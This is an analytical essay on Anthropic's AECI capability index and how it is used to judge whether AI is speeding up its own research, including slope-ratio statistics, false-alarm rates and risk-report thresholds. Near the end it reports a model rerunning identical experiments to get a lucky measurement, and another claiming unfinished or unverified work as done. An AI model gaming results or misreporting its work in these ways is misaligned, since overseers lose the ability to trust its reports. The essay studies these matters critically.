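Anthropic introduced its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the AECI, with Mythos Preview in April 2026. The AECI applies Epoch's formula to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public collection, and to hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones. Anthropic treats different settings of a model, such as with and without step-by-step reasoning, as separate models.

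Only a few models and benchmarks link the internal results to the public ones, so an AECI score isn't comparable with a public ECI score. This probably matters little for the trend, which compares Claude models with each other. A bigger drawback is that outsiders can't check Anthropic's own numbers, although they can repeat the method on public scores.

The index also has too few hard benchmarks. Most of its benchmarks are below Mythos Preview's level and barely separate the newest models. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 130, models rated 159 and 162 should score 94.8% and 96.1%. If the difficulty were 160, their expected scores would be 47.5% and 55%, a gap almost six times as wide.

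Anthropic calculates the index's 95% intervals by refitting it 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. This can understate the uncertainty. For a plain average, leaving out a random fifth of the items changes the result only about half as much as drawing a new set would. If the AECI behaves similarly and Anthropic made no correction, the intervals should be about twice as wide.

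### One jump, three slope ratios

To test whether progress is accelerating, Anthropic takes the highest-scoring setting of each Claude model and keeps only models that set a new record. It then fits a line with one bend. The slope ratio is the slope after the bend divided by the slope before it. Anthropic tried the bend at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

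The ratios are all above 1, but they don't show whether the pace had doubled, because a single jump could produce a similar spread. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it fitted a straight line to eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose by about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it. Suppose all the older models lie exactly on the line and the new slope runs straight from the bend to Mythos Preview.

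| Time from bend to Mythos Preview | Rise at the old pace | Actual rise | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.3 points | 8.1 points | 3.6 |
| 4 months | 4.5 points | 10.3 points | 2.3 |
| 6 months | 6.8 points | 12.6 points | 1.9 |

The jump is 5.8 points in every row, and the ratio falls only because the same jump is spread over more time. A line with one bend can only represent a jump as faster growth, as with the arrival of reasoning models in Epoch's data. One new model isn't enough to tell whether there was a jump or faster growth.

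Anthropic checked the result by leaving out groups of benchmarks and models. It also refitted the index as of each past release, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had at first looked like a break in the trend. The company says these checks confirmed that the ratio was relatively stable. But it concluded that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and method, which makes the direction of the change more believable than its size.

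Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty. It used those its staff regularly track, and acknowledges that this is a form of selection. A company may track most closely the skills it is trying hardest to improve.

### Simulated accelerations and false alarms

Ho and colleagues tested a similar method on simulated data, where they knew whether progress had accelerated. In a typical simulation, 600 models appeared over ten years, and each had scores on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. Ability rose steadily until a chosen date and then at least twice as fast, while the benchmarks kept getting harder at the old pace. The researchers fitted ratings to the simulated scores, drew a line with one bend through the best models and counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one passed a threshold.

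With moderate noise, the method detected a twofold acceleration within two to three months if all models sped up. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. The size of the acceleration mattered surprisingly little, and a fourfold one took almost as long to detect as a twofold one.

When progress was steady, however, the method reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. This makes the quick detection less impressive, since a method with frequent false alarms will also tend to report an acceleration soon after a real change. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, and suggest that methods designed for repeated testing over time might do better.

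Bayes' rule gives the probability that such an alarm is correct. If there is a 20% chance that progress has accelerated, 200 of 1,000 cases would involve a real acceleration. If the method detects 90% of these, it would raise 180 correct alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 38%, it would also raise 304 false alarms in the 800 steady cases. The probability of a real acceleration after an alarm is therefore 180 / 484, or about 37%.

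| False-alarm rate | Probability of acceleration after an alarm | After no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 62% | 3% |
| 38% | 37% | 4% |
| 54% | 29% | 5% |

An alarm raises the probability of an acceleration to 38%, not quite double its starting value, while the absence of an alarm cuts it to a fifth of its starting value. This supports Anthropic's use of the index to rule accelerations out, but only if the method detects most of them. If it detected half, the probability after no alarm would be 17%, hardly lower than at the start.

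The error rates of Anthropic's test are unknown. The test differs from the simulated one because Anthropic chooses the position of the bend instead of estimating it, and its trend line includes only a handful of models. With so few models, it would probably take longer to distinguish a real acceleration from a jump.

### Anthropic's four reasons

Anthropic accepted that its models' progress had bent upwards, but gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the pace.

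The most direct evidence came from interviews, in which the people behind the advances Anthropic could identify confirmed that they had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time. If that is right, it largely settles what caused the bend. Anthropic gave outside reviewers more detail but kept the advances secret, and it admits that it can support this reason less well in public than its others.

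Anthropic also argued that a model can speed up work only on later models, so the bend reflects whatever help earlier models gave, and Mythos Preview's own effect was still to come. This is correct, but it also limits how reassuring the index can be, because even a straight trend in April could not have shown that Mythos Preview wouldn't speed up work on its successors.

The third reason came from a survey of technical staff, who estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic argues that this speeds up overall progress by much less than fourfold, because research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale. It estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger.

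This argument depends on the elasticity, which describes how strongly progress responds to researchers' productivity. Suppose the pace of progress is multiplied by the productivity gain raised to the power e, where e is the elasticity. If a 40-fold gain is needed to double the pace, e is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by about 30%. If e were 0.5, a fourfold gain would double the pace. Anthropic doesn't publish the elasticity estimate behind its conclusion, so outsiders can't tell how much room for error there is.

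Finally, staff had made several early claims that Mythos Preview had independently produced a major research result. Anthropic followed these up and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges some selection bias, because it checked only claims of success and would have missed any contribution that nobody noticed.

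### Whether the later models sped up further

Claude Opus 4.7 was only about one point above the old trend line, and Opus 4.8 was also on trend. Neither beat Mythos Preview, so neither affected the slope ratio. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports the next record, which came in June. The system card for Opus 5 reports a slightly higher score.

| Model | AECI | 95% interval | Benchmarks |
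|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, refitted in June | 158.9 | 156.2–162.8 | |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 157.3–165.4 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 162.1 | 158.0–167.3 | 40 |

Anthropic argued that if AI had started a feedback loop, Mythos 5 should have been further above the old trend than Mythos Preview was. Instead, it was above the trend by about the same amount, as if the old line had shifted up without getting steeper. The point estimates fit this well. Mythos 5 scored 2.4 points higher than Mythos Preview, which was released nine weeks earlier, a pace of almost 14 points a year.

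Nine weeks is too short for a reliable conclusion, however. Starting from Mythos Preview's 158.9, these are the scores to expect of Mythos 5 under three assumptions:

| Pace after Mythos Preview | Expected score for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| No progress | 158.9 |
| Old pace, 13.6 points a year | 161.3 |
| Doubled pace, 27.2 points a year | 163.6 |

All three are inside Mythos 5's interval. The difference between the two models may be more certain than their separate scores, because both scores depend partly on the same benchmarks, but Anthropic gives no interval for the difference. Anthropic also used the highest score of any Mythos Preview snapshot. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, which slightly biases the comparison towards finding slow growth.

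Opus 5 was the first model of the smaller Opus class to score above the old trend. Anthropic called the picture inconclusive and didn't treat the score as a further acceleration. Opus 5 was statistically level with Mythos 5, and Anthropic later measured Claude Mythos 5.1 at 161.98. Three models in a row with nearly the same score are better evidence against a feedback loop than Mythos 5 alone, but this pause could be temporary, as the summer's pause on Epoch's public index was.

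A company's best models may also be unreleased. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes an internal system called Model 2, which the company does not plan to release. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored only 1.5 AECI points above Mythos 5, about a month of progress, but did much better on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers.

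| Model | Researcher-substitution score |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |

Mowshowitz suspects that the AECI underrates Model 2 because Anthropic built it for internal research and gave it fewer general skills. Of the other two models, Mythos 5 has the higher AECI score but did worse on the substitution test, which supports the idea that the two measures can diverge. The threshold concerns research ability, and for that purpose the general index ranked these two models in the wrong order. As with hacking, a specialised test could give an earlier warning.

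### Whether equal steps are equal gains

A slope ratio treats every index point as the same amount of progress. The benchmark scores can't confirm this, because a stretched scale would fit them equally well. The choice of scale can affect the ratio as much as where the bend is placed. If a point near Mythos Preview's level represented one and a half times as much real progress as an earlier point, the ratio of 1.86 would become 2.8. If it represented two-thirds as much, the ratio would be 1.2.

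Changing the unit has an even larger effect. According to the line Ho and colleagues fitted between their index and METR's measurements, steady progress on the index multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6 each year. Progress that adds the same number of index points every year would therefore look like a huge acceleration when measured in hours of human work, because each year's gain would be about 7.6 times the last.

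If the index's scale is stretched, a sudden change of pace still shows near the date when it happens, but this only partly supports Anthropic's case. The later segment of its line covers a few months, while the earlier one starts with Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, and covers a wide range of abilities over which the value of a point could have changed.

Defining progress by time, as in "two years of progress in one", still depends on the choice of scale. To say that a new model arrived a year early, one must estimate when the old trend would have reached its level. No earlier model was that capable, so the estimate comes from extending the old trend line, which is straight only on the chosen scale.

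Anthropic's procedure accounts for part of this objection. If Anthropic finds an acceleration, it asks whether AI was the cause and, separately, whether faster growth in measured capability means faster progress in AI research. Answering the second question requires evidence from outside the index, such as how quickly researchers complete projects of a known size.

### How much the index counted in the decisions

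The index didn't decide whether Mythos Preview had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's main reason for concluding that it hadn't was that staff had used the model extensively and it didn't seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer made this judgement after talking to employees and observing their work. (Anthropic kept the model from general release because of its hacking skills, a decision that the policy did not require.)

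The supporting evidence was thin. In a survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic also published examples of poor judgement. In one, after the model finished speeding up a program, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement. Such examples show a model's weaknesses but don't measure how much it speeds up the people who work around them. Anthropic said it was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

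For Mythos 5, Anthropic drew its examples from 886 everyday uses. In 41 of them the model stated a guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or verified when it wasn't. METR also tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. It found the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, and thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But the tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on the model's ability, and METR relied partly on information from Anthropic.

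To judge whether progress is accelerating, Anthropic combined the AECI with internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research. It publishes only some of these measures, including in *When AI builds itself*, an article on AI systems that help to build their successors. In June, the company said the speed-up was "well short" of a sustained doubling, but in the later system card for Opus 5 it said only "short".

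The August Risk Report continued in this direction. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a large majority of the code merged into Anthropic's products, and that the company believed AI had sped up its research significantly but not yet doubled its pace. Capabilities grew faster than linearly, according to *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on LessWrong. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

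METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the February 2026 report, which covered models up to Opus 4.6. METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk, in part because it didn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up research well before fully automating it. The AECI helps fill this gap because it can detect faster progress even while people still do much of the work. In May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report, and published an updated review alongside the original.

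Mowshowitz objects to how companies apply such thresholds. Anthropic had reworded its definitions, and Mowshowitz expects that if any leading company's model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. Mowshowitz thought the new wording for automated research seemed acceptable, but wants companies to honour thresholds even when they think a particular case shouldn't count.

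A similar objection applies to Anthropic's use of the AECI. In April the index showed a bend, with one estimate of its size below a doubling of the slope and another above, and Anthropic used other evidence to explain it. In June the index showed no further bend, and Anthropic counted this as evidence that the threshold had not been crossed. Treating the two results differently is legitimate for a test meant to rule out a doubling, but the June result was too imprecise to do so. Anthropic could make the test more demanding by announcing in advance where it will place the bend, how many months of data it needs, and what slope ratio would lead it to investigate or take precautions.
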